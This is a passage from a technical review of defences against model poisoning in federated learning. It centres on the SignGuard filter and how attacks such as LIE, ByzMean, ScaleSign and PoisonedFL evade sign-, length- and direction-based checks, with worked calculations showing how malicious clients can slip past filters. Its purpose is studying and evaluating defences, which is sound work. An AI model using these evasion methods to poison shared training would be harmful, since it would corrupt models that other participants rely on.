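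With non-IID data, the bucketing paper's error bound includes an extra term of order βζ². Momentum removes the error due to noise, but this term remains as a floor. The result applies to Krum and the median when the server first averages the updates in small random groups, or buckets. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing makes honest inputs more alike only on average over the random groupings, and that it can multiply the malicious share of inputs. If ten of 50 clients are malicious and each bucket holds two updates, up to 40% of the buckets can contain a malicious update.

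Momentum would also make the attack less harmful but leave a sign filter such as SignGuard less evidence of it. With α = 0.1 and a steady mean gradient, noise variance falls to about 5% of its value without momentum, so an attacker who wants to stay within the noise must make smaller shifts. In the earlier example with a ratio spread of 0.2, a LIE attack with z = 0.3 would then give the median the wrong sign on 13% of coordinates instead of 43%. But the malicious vector would have 37% positive signs instead of 7%, much closer to the 50% in honest vectors.

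Xu and colleagues trained with a momentum of 0.9, but in their algorithm clients send plain gradients, so the momentum presumably acts after aggregation. Momentum applied at that stage preserves the attackers' shift, and the impossibility result still applies.

### Client histories and the loss of anonymity

The server can also keep the history itself. One example is MUD-HoG, by Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*. For each client, the server stores the last three gradients, whose average is the short history, and the sum of all past gradients, the long history. It then sorts the clients in four steps:

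1. Reject a client as sign-flipping if its short history has a negative cosine with the median short history.
2. Cluster the remaining short histories to find clients that add random noise.
3. Split the remaining long histories into two groups with K-Means and reject the smaller one, which should contain clients that swap labels.
4. Give half weight to honest clients with poor data, such as blurred images, which it recognises by their lower cosine with the median.

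Gupta and colleagues tested this on 40 clients with non-IID data, using a mixture of these attacks. As the malicious share rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points in two series of tests. With the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, accuracy fell by 10.5 and 13.2 points. They give no convergence proof, assume that attackers are active in every round, and acknowledge that stealthier attackers may escape detection.

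They did not test LIE. The first step would miss it, since a LIE vector in the running example has a cosine of about 0.55 with the honest mean. The long history is more promising, because over t rounds the accumulated shift in each coordinate grows to 0.3t standard deviations, while honest noise grows only to √t standard deviations. After about 11 rounds, the attacker is therefore farther from the mean than a typical honest client. But the effect of lasting differences between honest clients' data also grows in proportion to t, so long records cannot overcome the second impossibility result.

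MUD-HoG's server must link each client's messages from round to round, which SignGuard's threat model rules out. Client momentum doesn't require this, because each client keeps its own history, but a curious server could still link the messages. With α = 0.1, the noise in two successive messages from the same client has a correlation of 0.9, which makes them easy to match over a million coordinates.

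When the server selects clients at random, it is harder to avoid identifying them. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) notes that most robust methods assume all clients take part in every round, and that when only some do, attackers may form a majority of those selected. In its method, the server stores each client's latest momentum and includes it, with a declining weight, when that client is absent. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and 10% selected per round, this method had the highest accuracy of those compared. The server has to store one full vector per identified client, which takes about 400 GB for 100,000 clients and a model with a million parameters.

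Histories also help only if the attackers stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues show that their first limit applies to every algorithm if different clients can be malicious in each round, and they suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, add that a client that turns honest may still send an average contaminated by its earlier gradients. The theory calls for momentum over about √T rounds, or 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. More than a third of the contamination would then remain 100 rounds after the client turned honest. For IID data, they propose a method with a much shorter memory that nearly keeps the best known convergence rate if the set of attackers changes in at most about √T rounds.

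## SignGuard's own tests against fixed attacks

SignGuard's theorem assumes that the filter works, so evidence that it does must come from experiments. Xu and colleagues published their experiments and code in *SignGuard* (2021), which appeared at the ICDCS conference in 2022.

SignGuard's tests simulated 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and trained models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG News (news articles sorted by topic). Each client sent one gradient per round, and in the main tests the clients had IID data. These conditions favour a filter that compares clients with each other, because honest gradients differ only by noise.

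The malicious clients used one of eight attacks:

- random vectors
- honest gradients with added noise
- gradients computed on swapped labels
- sign-flipping, where each malicious client sends the negative of an honest gradient
- LIE
- Min-Max
- Min-Sum
- ByzMean, a new attack that Xu and colleagues designed

None of these is a backdoor, so the tests cover only untargeted poisoning.

Several rival rules need to know how many clients are malicious. Xu and colleagues gave them the true number, which a real server would have to guess. SignGuard doesn't use this number, so the comparison favours those rivals in this respect.

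### The ByzMean attack

ByzMean gives the attackers full control of the plain mean, while some of them send vectors that a robust rule might accept. Let v be the vector they want the mean to equal. Of the f malicious clients, f₁ send v itself and the other f₂ = f − f₁ all send

u = ((n − f₁)v − Σ gᵢ) / f₂, summed over the honest clients i.

The malicious and honest gradients then add up to nv, so their mean is v. The attackers need to know the sum of the honest gradients.

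Xu and colleagues split the malicious clients equally between the two groups. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, each group has five, and the second group sends u = 9v − 8ḡ, where ḡ is the average honest gradient. The attackers can take v from any other attack. If v is the LIE vector ḡ − 0.3σ, then u is ḡ − 2.7σ.

The mean then moves by the full 0.3σ, compared with 0.06σ if all ten clients had sent ordinary LIE vectors. In the earlier example where the ratio of mean to noise has a spread of 0.2, the larger shift raises the share of wrong signs in the plain mean from 12% to 43%. A robust rule may discard the second group and still accept the first, which consists of ordinary LIE vectors.

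SignGuard's length filter might miss both groups. If the total variance of the honest noise is 25 times the squared length of the mean, u is about 2.7 times as long as a typical honest gradient, just below the filter's upper limit of 3. But u is easy to spot from its signs, because a shift of 2.7σ makes almost every coordinate negative.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

With no attack and no defence, the model correctly classified 93.16% of the test images. The table gives the accuracy in percent under two of the attacks.

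| Aggregation rule | LIE | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 42.58 | 21.17 |
| Bulyan | 74.52 | 29.87 |
| DnC | 47.37 | 52.94 |
| SignGuard | 92.93 | 92.56 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so SignGuard's drops in accuracy of 0.23 and 0.60 percentage points correspond to 23 and 60 images. Chance could explain differences this small, but not the gaps between SignGuard and the other rules.

Giving Multi-Krum the number of attackers doesn't help if it removes honest clients and keeps the attackers. This happens under LIE, whose vectors get the lowest Krum scores, as calculated earlier, and also under Min-Max, even though its step is larger. If S is the average squared distance of an honest gradient from the mean, and the attackers shift by one standard deviation, each malicious vector has a Krum score of about 58S and each honest gradient about 77S.

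These figures are the best accuracy the model reached during training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the same convention, taking the model with the highest validation accuracy as the output. But a server without clean data can't tell which round was best, and would normally use the last model. If a rule let an attack through, the model may have peaked early and then become much worse, so its final accuracy may be below even the low figures in the table. A model has to train successfully for a long time to reach 92.93%, so SignGuard didn't fail early in training, but its accuracy could have declined after the peak.

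### DnC and why it may have missed LIE

DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, is the defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside Min-Max and Min-Sum. Its premise is that a harmful group of updates must differ from the honest ones along some direction. In each round the server does the following:

1. Draw b coordinates at random and keep only those from every update.
2. Subtract the mean of all the updates.
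3. Find the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Score each client by the square of its update's component in this direction.
5. Remove the cf clients with the highest scores, where f is the number of malicious clients and c is a constant.

The server can repeat this with different coordinates and keep only clients that pass every time. It then averages their full updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used 10,000 coordinates, one repetition and c = 1 in their IID tests, so DnC removed exactly as many clients as there were attackers.

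They had much better results with DnC than Xu and colleagues did. With 20% of clients malicious, the worst attack they tried lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for AlexNet and 6.3 for VGG11, two image networks. Xu and colleagues used ResNet-18 and found losses of about 46 points under LIE and 40 under Min-Max.

A rough calculation suggests why DnC could fail against LIE. Suppose that the noise is independent across coordinates. With ten identical LIE vectors among 50 updates, the shift contributes

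40(0.2z)²S + 10(0.8z)²S = 8z²S

to the total squared variation along its own direction. At z = 0.3 this is 0.72S. A direction that points along the noise of a single honest client contributes about S, which is more. DnC therefore picks a direction made up of honest noise. The LIE vectors contain no noise of their own, so they get low scores, and DnC removes ten honest clients. The malicious share of the updates it averages rises from 20% to 25%.

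Shejwalkar and Houmansadr prove that DnC's approach can separate honest and malicious updates if the squared distance between their means is at least 6s²/ε, where s² bounds the variance in every direction and ε is the malicious share. Over 10,000 coordinates with independent noise of variance s², the LIE shift has a squared length of 900s², far above the required 30s². But their proof concerns the distributions that updates come from, and the server receives only 50 updates. In a sample that small, some directions vary much more than s² by chance.

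The calculation doesn't explain the result under Min-Max. A shift of one standard deviation would contribute 8S, which DnC should find easily. But real gradients have correlated coordinates. If a quarter of the honest variation lay along one direction, 40 honest clients would contribute 10S there and again hide the attack. The table gives DnC's results in only one experiment. Its developers found it considerably more robust in their tests, and the difference may also come from the networks or the settings.

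### The weak case: reversed gradients

Plain SignGuard handles sign-flipping worse than LIE, although sign-flipping is a much simpler attack. This is because reversing a gradient doesn't change its length and, if its signs are nearly balanced, barely changes the percentages of positive and negative elements. For example, a gradient with 49% positive and 48% negative elements becomes one with 48% positive and 49% negative.

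On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that plain SignGuard kept on average 39% of the malicious gradients and 69% of the honest ones. With ten malicious clients and 40 honest ones, the trusted set therefore contained

0.39 × 10 = 3.9 malicious gradients and 0.69 × 40 = 27.6 honest ones.

Malicious gradients made up 3.9/31.5, or about 12%, of those the filter accepted, compared with 20% without it. The filter accepted a larger share of the honest gradients than of the malicious ones, so it did get some information from the signs. But it also discarded almost a third of the honest gradients.

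It is worth asking whether this trade helped. Suppose the server averages h honest gradients and m reversed ones. Each honest gradient is the true mean μ plus noise, and each reversed one is −μ plus noise. Their sum contains (h − m)μ, while the noise variance is proportional to h + m. The average therefore has the same ratio of signal to noise as an average of

(h − m)² / (h + m)

honest gradients. For SignGuard's trusted set this is 23.7²/31.5, or about 18. For the plain mean of all 50 clients it is 30²/50, which is also 18. By this measure, plain SignGuard was no better than having no defence. Its average step is longer, 0.75μ instead of 0.6μ, but the server could get the same effect by raising the learning rate. The calculation uses average acceptance rates and ignores clipping, so the result in any single round may differ.

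An aggregate of 0.75μ still points in the right direction. Sign-flipped gradients of ordinary length slow training, but a model can recover by training longer. The weakness is more serious if attackers coordinate and send a large multiple of the reversed mean, as in the earlier example with −5.1μ.

SignGuard-Sim, which adds cosine similarity to the sign shares, lowered the malicious share of the trusted set to about 3%. Even if this set were no larger than plain SignGuard's, it would be equivalent to about 28 honest gradients instead of 18. The improvement makes sense because reversing a gradient also reverses the sign of its cosine similarity.

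Operators have good reason to prefer SignGuard-Sim to plain SignGuard. The plain version does very well against LIE, but an attacker who knows almost nothing about the other clients can get past it by flipping every sign.

### What each component contributes

Xu and colleagues also tested SignGuard-Sim with some of its components switched off. Against attackers that reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 100, clustering alone gave an accuracy of 25.29%, while clustering combined with a length limit gave more than 92%.

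Clustering on sign shares and cosines ignores length, so any reversed gradient that it misses does 100 times as much damage. Suppose that 3% of the trusted set is malicious, as in the sign-flipping test. The average is then

0.97μ − 0.03 × 100μ = −2.03μ,

so training moves the wrong way at twice the normal speed. If the server shortens every gradient to the median length, the same 3% leaves 0.94μ.

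The attackers multiplied their gradients by 100 when the length filter was off, but only by 3 when it was on, because the filter would have rejected anything longer. The rise from 25.29% to over 92% is therefore between two different attacks. The length filter helps by forcing the attackers to use a smaller factor. With a factor of 3 and no clipping, a malicious share of 3% would leave 0.88μ, which is enough for training to continue.

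The result also depends on the clustering. At a factor of 3, plain SignGuard's malicious share of 12% would leave 0.75μ with clipping but only 0.50μ without it. Clipping therefore matters more for an operator who uses only sign shares than for one who also uses cosine similarity.

### More attackers

Xu and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%. They report that SignGuard lost little accuracy even at 40%, while the other rules got much worse as the number of attackers grew.

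With 40% of clients malicious, some competing defenses were outside the range their guarantees cover. Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 11 malicious clients in 50, so it no longer applies at 30%. Krum's covers up to 23. SignGuard has no comparable limit, but it needs the honest clients to form the largest cluster. With 30 honest clients and 20 identical malicious ones, the filter would fail if a third of the honest clients ended up in other clusters.

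The table uses the acceptance rates for sign-flipping to estimate roughly how the weak case changes with the number of attackers. It assumes that plain SignGuard always keeps 39% of malicious gradients and 69% of honest ones, although Xu and colleagues measured these rates only with 20% attackers. Each figure is the number of honest gradients whose average would have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

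| Malicious clients | No filter | Plain SignGuard | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 26 | 45 |
| 20% | 18 | 18 | 40 |
| 30% | 8 | 11 | 35 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 | 30 |

With few attackers, the filter does more harm than good against this attack, because losing honest gradients hurts more than removing malicious ones helps. The filter is useful when there are many attackers, but still far from perfect. The real acceptance rates probably get worse as the malicious share rises, since a larger group of attackers has more influence on where the clusters form.

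### Attacks that change during training

A defence that works against each attack separately might still fail if the attackers switch between them, so Xu and colleagues had the malicious clients pick an attack at random in each epoch (one pass through the training data). SignGuard's accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack, while accuracy under other defences fluctuated widely.

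This result is to be expected, because plain SignGuard filters every round from scratch and has no earlier estimate that a new attack could invalidate. The test is more informative about recovery. If an attack gets through for one epoch, the model starts the next in a worse state, and momentum carries some of the bad updates forward. SignGuard evidently let through too little for this to matter.

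Random switching is still easier to defend against than deliberate switching. An attacker who could see which attack was working would keep using it, whereas these clients changed attacks after one epoch whether or not the attack had worked.

### Clients with different data

Xu and colleagues also tested SignGuard on non-IID data. They distributed a share s of the examples among the clients at random, and sorted the rest by class before dividing them up, with s set to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. At s = 0.3, most of a client's examples can come from a few classes. They report that SignGuard still performed well.

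These tests address the most obvious objection to the IID results, that honest clients with different data might split into several clusters. But even at s = 0.3, every client has some examples from the common pool, which keep its gradients similar to those of other clients. Clients that hold only one or two classes, or that take many local steps before sending an update, would be a harder test.

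### A fixed menu of attacks

Several of the eight attacks are similar. LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum all shift the mean gradient in the direction −σ, as does ByzMean when it is built on LIE. SignGuard's design is based on an analysis of this shift, so if it does well against one of these attacks, it will probably do well against the others.

The missing directions matter more on some datasets than on others. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, −σ lowered accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for the inverse unit vector and 16.3 for the inverse sign. On MNIST, however, the inverse sign did the most damage, by at least 3 points. Xu and colleagues' MNIST results therefore omit the most damaging direction, which can also leave the sign shares unchanged.

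Xu and colleagues leave white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole defence, and adaptive attacks to future work. Their attackers know the honest gradients, but neither LIE nor Min-Max accounts for SignGuard's sign shares. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did design an attack against their own defence, DnC. It searches for the step that gets the most malicious updates past DnC, and in all their IID tests it did more damage than any of the fixed attacks.

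## Tests with attackers who know the filter

An adaptive attacker designs its updates to evade the specific defence in use. A real attacker could do this against SignGuard, since its code is public.

### What an attacker can know

Besides the procedure itself, attackers may learn some of what happens in a particular training run. Each kind of knowledge removes a different assumption:

- **The honest updates.** Without them, an attacker has to guess what a normal update looks like. For sign shares the guess is easy. The shares are averages over many coordinates, so with IID data, one honest update that the attacker computes on its own data has almost the same shares as everyone else's.
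- **The statistic.** SignGuard relies on harmful updates having unusual sign shares as a side effect. An attacker who knows that the server counts signs can look for a harmful update without this side effect.
- **The thresholds.** An attacker who knows how far an update may lie from the honest cluster doesn't need a safety margin. In SignGuard this mainly concerns the Mean-Shift bandwidth. The upper length limit matters less, because the server shortens accepted updates to the median length anyway.
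- **The random choice of coordinates.** An attacker who knew which coordinates the server would count could adjust only those. The server can prevent this by drawing the coordinates after the updates arrive.
- **The result of earlier rounds.** The server sends each new model to the clients, so attackers can check whether their updates moved it. An attack that fails at first may therefore improve.

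If a method compares signs with a reference, an attacker who knows the filter also needs to know or estimate that reference. FLAIR uses the last change to the global model, which any client that receives two successive models can compute exactly. AlignIns and FedSECA build their references from the current round's updates, which an attacker has to see or estimate.

### Why sign shares are easy to match

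The shares of positive, negative and zero coordinates contain very little information about an update with a million coordinates. Shuffling an honest update's coordinates changes neither these shares nor the update's length, so plain SignGuard has no basis for rejecting the result, even if it points in a very different direction.

A filter that only requires about half the signs to be positive accepts almost every possible pattern of plus and minus signs. Over a million coordinates, nearly all patterns have between 49.8% and 50.2% positive signs, and about one in 1,250 has exactly half.

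Sampling the coordinates at random doesn't help against an attacker who matches the honest shares of each sign across the whole update. A large random sample has nearly the same shares as the whole update, so the attacker will match them in the sample too, without knowing which coordinates the server draws.

If honest updates have unequal shares of positive and negative signs, the attacker may have to change some signs, but this need not weaken the attack much. The filter counts every sign equally, so the attacker can change the signs of the coordinates closest to zero. When coordinates follow a normal distribution around zero, the 10% closest to zero contribute only about 0.05% of the update's squared length.

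Of the fixed attacks, sign-flipping changes the share of each sign least, and it also did the most damage to plain SignGuard on CIFAR-10. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 93.03% to 88.61%, while accuracy stayed above 92% under each of the other seven attacks. The sign filter still blocks LIE, but attackers who know about the filter can choose a different attack.

### ScaleSign

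In *Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called ScaleSign to defeat SignGuard. It has two components. One scales malicious gradients to raise their cosine similarity, and the other modifies their sign statistics. According to the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), the second component matches the shares of positive, zero and negative signs to those of honest clients. Yang and colleagues say both components change the gradients' magnitudes as little as possible. They also prove that the malicious gradients have closer cosine similarity than honest ones, which can also be true of LIE vectors.

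One attack has a reported success rate of up to 98.23% against SignGuard, but the paper's abstract does not define success or give the number of attackers or the datasets. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* says the result is for CIFAR-10, but it also credits the attack with a 41.78% improvement that the abstract attributes to the defence, so its account is not very reliable.

The 98.23% "success" rate could be the share of malicious gradients that pass the filter. SignGuard would then have removed almost none of them, but the figure alone wouldn't show how much they harmed the model. Some papers on poisoning use "success" to mean the model's error rate, but that is probably not the meaning here if the dataset was CIFAR-10. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 90%, so a model with an error rate of 98.23% would do much worse than chance.

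Yang and colleagues' comparison with their own defence, MSGuard, is better evidence of harm. Under ScaleSign, MSGuard's accuracy was up to 41.78% higher than SignGuard's. SignGuard's accuracy in that setting was therefore at most 58% if the figure is in percentage points, or 71% if it is a relative improvement. Either way, SignGuard performed badly in at least one setting, although the abstract doesn't give the model's accuracy without an attack.

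Other researchers have started to test against this kind of attack. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes an attack in which malicious clients adjust both the signs and the sizes of their updates to make them harder for sign-based filters to detect.

### What MSGuard's extra tests can add

MSGuard combines sign statistics with cosine similarity and a spectral method. Spectral methods such as DnC look for a direction in which the updates vary unusually strongly. A calculation with the running example shows why the cosine and spectral tests are more restrictive than sign shares.

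The table shows how the attackers can push the average as they have to match more statistics. It assumes that 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and that their updates have the same length as honest ones and all pass the filter. It also assumes that the noise in an honest update has 25 times the squared length of the mean gradient μ, and that μ has balanced signs. "Sideways" means perpendicular to μ, and the last column gives only the part of the push that the attackers control, in multiples of the length of μ.

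| Statistics the attackers must match | Average along μ | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.22 | 0 |
| Length and sign shares | −0.22 | 0 |
| Length, sign shares and cosine with μ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All of these, and no direction with more variation than one honest client's noise | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Checking sign shares as well as length does not help here, because the attackers can still send −5.1μ and reverse training. The cosine test prevents the reversal, but an honest update in this example has a cosine of only 0.20 with μ. An attacker can match that cosine with 96% of its update's squared length perpendicular to μ. If all ten attackers choose the same perpendicular direction, the average update moves as far in that direction as it does along μ. The spectral test reduces this push by about two thirds. Noise in individual honest updates can still mask a smaller push, as it does when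 LIE is used against DnC.

These idealised tests assume a known honest mean and IID data. MSGuard's server has to estimate what is normal from updates that include malicious ones, and it would have to allow more variation if honest clients had different data. The calculation therefore supports the choice of tests but doesn't predict MSGuard's accuracy.

According to the abstract, MSGuard withstands most existing attacks, including ScaleSign. But Yang and colleagues designed ScaleSign to defeat SignGuard and rules based on cosine similarity or distance, not to evade MSGuard's spectral test. The abstract mentions no attack designed to pass all three of MSGuard's tests at once. The 41.78% gain is evidence that MSGuard stops the attack that motivated it, and SignGuard had roughly the same kind of evidence for LIE.

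### PoisonedFL: the same direction in every round

A small sideways push may do little harm in one round. It becomes more dangerous if the attackers repeat it, because the pushes add up, while the noise in honest clients' updates changes direction from round to round and largely cancels.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack based on this effect. The attacker draws a random sign for every parameter at the start, and all the malicious clients push each parameter in that direction throughout training. If the global model isn't moving as intended, the attacker assumes that the server has filtered out the malicious updates and makes later ones smaller. The attacker needs no information about honest clients or the defence beyond the global models that every client receives.

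The random direction is unrelated to the training task. Xie and colleagues rely on the observation that a model becomes inaccurate if it moves far enough in almost any random direction. A thousand equal steps in one direction move the model 1,000 step lengths from its starting point, but a thousand equal steps in unrelated random directions typically move it only about 32.

Their measurements suggest that earlier attacks lose much of their effect in this way. They trained a model on MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation and counted how often the signs of the malicious clients' updates changed between rounds. For the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of signs changed per round in roughly the first thousand rounds, and the model had a high error rate. Later, more than 40% changed per round and the model recovered. If the changes were independent, a thousand rounds at 40% would move a parameter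 only about as far as 39 steps in one direction.

#### Results

The experiments covered five datasets, with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. By default, a tenth of the clients took part in each round. The table gives percentage error rates on MNIST. Xie and colleagues gave the two older attacks access to every genuine client's local model, information that PoisonedFL doesn't use.

| Defence | Fang and colleagues' attack | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
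|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.43 | 8.52 | 86.49 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.66 | 5.66 | 88.73 |
| FLTrust | 4.61 | 12.56 | 88.65 |

Even FLTrust failed, although its server had 100 clean examples. The attack also worked when a filter caught most of the malicious updates. On the Purchase shopping records, only 32% passed Multi-Krum and 44% passed FLAME, a defence that clusters clients by the cosine similarity of their local models. A filter that looks adequate in a typical round may therefore fail over thousands of rounds if the malicious updates it misses all push the model in the same direction.

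#### What this means for sign-based filters

Xie and colleagues tested eight defences, none of them sign-based. A random sign vector over a million parameters has almost exactly 50% positive signs. If honest updates are also balanced and contain few zeros, SignGuard's sign filter has almost no difference to detect. Its length filter might not help either, because the attacker shrinks its updates when they have no effect. If many honest coordinates are zero, the malicious updates would be easier to recognise because they contain no zeros.

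Plain SignGuard decides each round from that round's updates alone, so it can't use the repetition as evidence. SignGuard-Sim can use some information from the previous round if it compares updates with the previous aggregate. In the running example, suppose all ten malicious updates passed the filter in the previous round and had the same length as honest ones. Repeating them gives a cosine of about 0.71 with the previous aggregate, compared with about 0.11 for honest updates, so the clustering could separate the two groups. If the server had blocked the attack in the previous round, the cosine would be about zero for malicious updates and 0.15 for honest ones, which would make the groups harder to separate.

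AlignIns might detect PoisonedFL within a single round, because all the malicious clients send the same signs and AlignIns also rejects updates with unusually high alignment. In the running example, if a tie counts as half a match, malicious clients would match the majority sign on about 87% of parameters, while honest clients would match it on about 55%. These calculations suggest which sign-based defences might withstand the attack, but experiments are needed to test this.

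#### A detector that tracks sign changes

Xie and colleagues tested a sign-based detector that they designed specifically against PoisonedFL. For each client, the server counts how many signs change from one round to the next and averages this count over recent rounds. It then sorts the clients into two groups by their averages, removes the group with fewer changes, and retrains the model. An unmodified PoisonedFL client never changes any signs, so it is easy to identify.

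The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* tests a version of the attack in which each fake client picks a small random share of coordinates in every round, reverses their signs and makes their values tiny. On CIFAR-10, once this share exceeded about 8%, the detector found none of the fake clients and the model was no better than random guessing. The change hardly weakens the attack, because the other 92% of coordinates still push in the chosen direction.

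Surprisingly, so few reversals were enough. If a client reverses a random 8% of its signs in each round, two successive updates differ on about 15% of signs. In the running example, two successive honest updates differ on about 49%, so the detector could still easily tell the two apart. Honest clients' signs must have been much steadier in the experiment, perhaps because the attack had already pushed the model into a state where their updates barely changed. A detector that tracks sign changes might therefore work better when honest updates are noisy, but it can't work with anonymous updates.

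### An attack near the edge of what defences accept

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested SignGuard directly against an attack called BAPerturb. The attack searches for updates that a defence would still accept but that gradually pull the model away from where it should go. It uses the previous global change as an estimate of the centre of the honest updates, chooses updates by their cosine similarity to that estimate, and then alters their directions, partly by changing signs. BAPerturb accounts for the general type of defence but isn't designed to match SignGuard's sign shares.

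Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST. A tenth of the clients took part in each of 2,000 rounds. Under BAPerturb, SignGuard's error rate was 7.9% on MNIST, 17.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 79.3% on CIFAR-10. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Defence | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGuard | 11.2 | 89.3 | 12.1 | 79.3 |
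| Robust Learning Rate | 77.6 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5 | 90.0 | 75.7 | 45.6 |
| DnC | 48.8 | 23.2 | 14.8 | 84.6 |
| FLAME | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

SignGuard stopped LIE, as expected from its design. Under Min-Max, however, the model's accuracy was close to random guessing, compared with 92.56% in SignGuard's own tests. The conditions here were harder, because each client trained for five passes over its data before sending an update and the server saw only a sample of clients per round. Even so, the large gap between Min-Max and the closely related Min-Sum is odd. One failed training run could explain it, since the table gives a single figure for each combination and no measure of variation between runs.

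Zhao and colleagues also leave the attacker's strength unclear, saying only that fewer than half of the clients were malicious. If the share was 40%, malicious clients would by chance be a majority in about 24 of the 2,000 rounds, violating SignGuard's assumptions. At 20%, this would practically never happen.

Robust Learning Rate, the other sign-based method in the comparison, did badly against every attack in the table. This is understandable, because it was designed for backdoor attacks and these attacks are untargeted.

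FLAME had the lowest error rate under BAPerturb, which fits the calculation that direction constrains attackers more than sign shares do. But FedPerturb, which changes only selected parameters, raised FLAME's error rate to 76.5%, compared with 12.8% for SignGuard. PoisonedFL also raised FLAME's error rate on CIFAR-10 to between 81% and 87% in six runs with different random directions. Either filter can therefore withstand attacks that defeat the other and still be unsafe.

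### Mixed and changing attacks

Malicious clients can also use several attacks at once. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one attack may help another. If a filter misses LIE updates, the global model gets worse, and honest clients that train from it send unusually large updates. The filter may then mistake these large updates for attacks and accept other malicious updates.

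FedGuard has the server send every client a few clean examples that it must train on, then check how confidently each client's model classifies them. The experiments used 30 clients, up to 90% of them malicious, and seven types of attack in every round, including backdoors, label flipping, sign-flipping and LIE. With 90% malicious clients and IID data, the model's accuracy on MNIST was 96.2%, compared with 98.6% for plain averaging without an attack. The comparison did not include a sign-based defence, and FedGuard needs the clean data that those defences are designed to avoid.

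Mixing attacks can help SignGuard, because different attacks often produce different sign shares, which makes the malicious clients less likely to form the largest cluster. But clients that flip their signs can still be grouped with the honest ones while the filter removes the more obvious attackers. If 90% of clients were malicious, SignGuard would probably fail even against mixed attacks. With 30 clients, three would be honest and 27 malicious, so each of the seven attacks would have about four clients, more than the whole honest group.

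Attackers may also behave honestly in some rounds. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious clients that each decided independently in every round whether to attack. This can help against a defence such as FLAIR, which trusts clients more if they have behaved well in the past. SignGuard keeps no record of clients, so neither behaving honestly nor being caught in one round affects how it treats an attacker in later rounds.

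EnCAgg reduces the updates to the two directions in which they vary most and clusters them by density. The server then uses at least two clients known to be honest to identify the honest cluster, even when it isn't the largest, so these clients serve a similar purpose to clean data. On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg's accuracy under the Min-Max attack was 80.6% with 10% malicious clients and 80.4% with 60%. Zhang and colleagues did not include a sign-based defence in this comparison either.

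### Does matching more statistics leave less room for damage?

Defenders argue that each additional test reduces the harm an attacker can do, because a malicious update that looks normal on every measure would have to closely resemble an honest one. The calculation for MSGuard supports this argument for tests of direction but not for tests of sign shares. Few experiments have measured how much additional tests reduce the harm.

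*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of its defence against attackers who know how it works. The defence summarises each update by several statistics, including its length, each layer's share of that length, its skewness, its number of near-zero coordinates and the weight of its largest coordinates. It rejects clients whose summaries are too far from the median. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that attackers who know this cannot both evade detection and poison the model effectively, a constraint they call "statistical handcuffs".

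That conclusion holds at most for the attacks that Mahdavi and colleagues tried. If an attacker rearranges the coordinates within each layer of an honest update, all of TinyGuard's statistics stay the same, because none of them depends on which parameter within a layer a value belongs to. TinyGuard uses more statistics than SignGuard but has the same weakness, so a better attack might evade detection and still do damage.

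Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against attackers who knew its rule and the honest gradients. These attackers kept their updates close to honest ones in the two directions that the filter uses and changed them in the others. With 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5%, but plain averaging without any defence reached 95.5%, so the attack was too weak to test the filter. The result with 60% malicious clients is more informative, because EnCAgg reached 94.7% and plain averaging only 73.1%. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between an attack's effectiveness and its stealth. However, the filter uses only two directions out of a million, so attackers could change the others in many ways, and the test covers only one of them.

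Adding more tests within a single round also has a limit. In the running example, the ten malicious updates can match honest ones in length, in their angles to honest updates and in their angles to each other, and still add up to a sideways push 0.32 times as long as μ. Any filter that uses only lengths and angles then gets the same input as it would if all 50 clients were honest. Noise from the honest clients moves the average further in a single round, by 0.63, but in a different direction each time. If the attackers repeat the same push for 100 rounds, their pushes add up to 32, while the noise adds up to about 6.

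Honest gradients would start to pull the model back as it drifted, so the real displacement would be smaller. Tests of direction can limit the damage in each round, but the example shows that a persistent attacker needs only a small effect that lasts, which the defenders' argument leaves out. Detecting that effect requires some record of earlier rounds, and the adapted version of PoisonedFL shows that attackers can try to evade detection based on those records too.

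## Independent comparisons and the conditions of deployed systems

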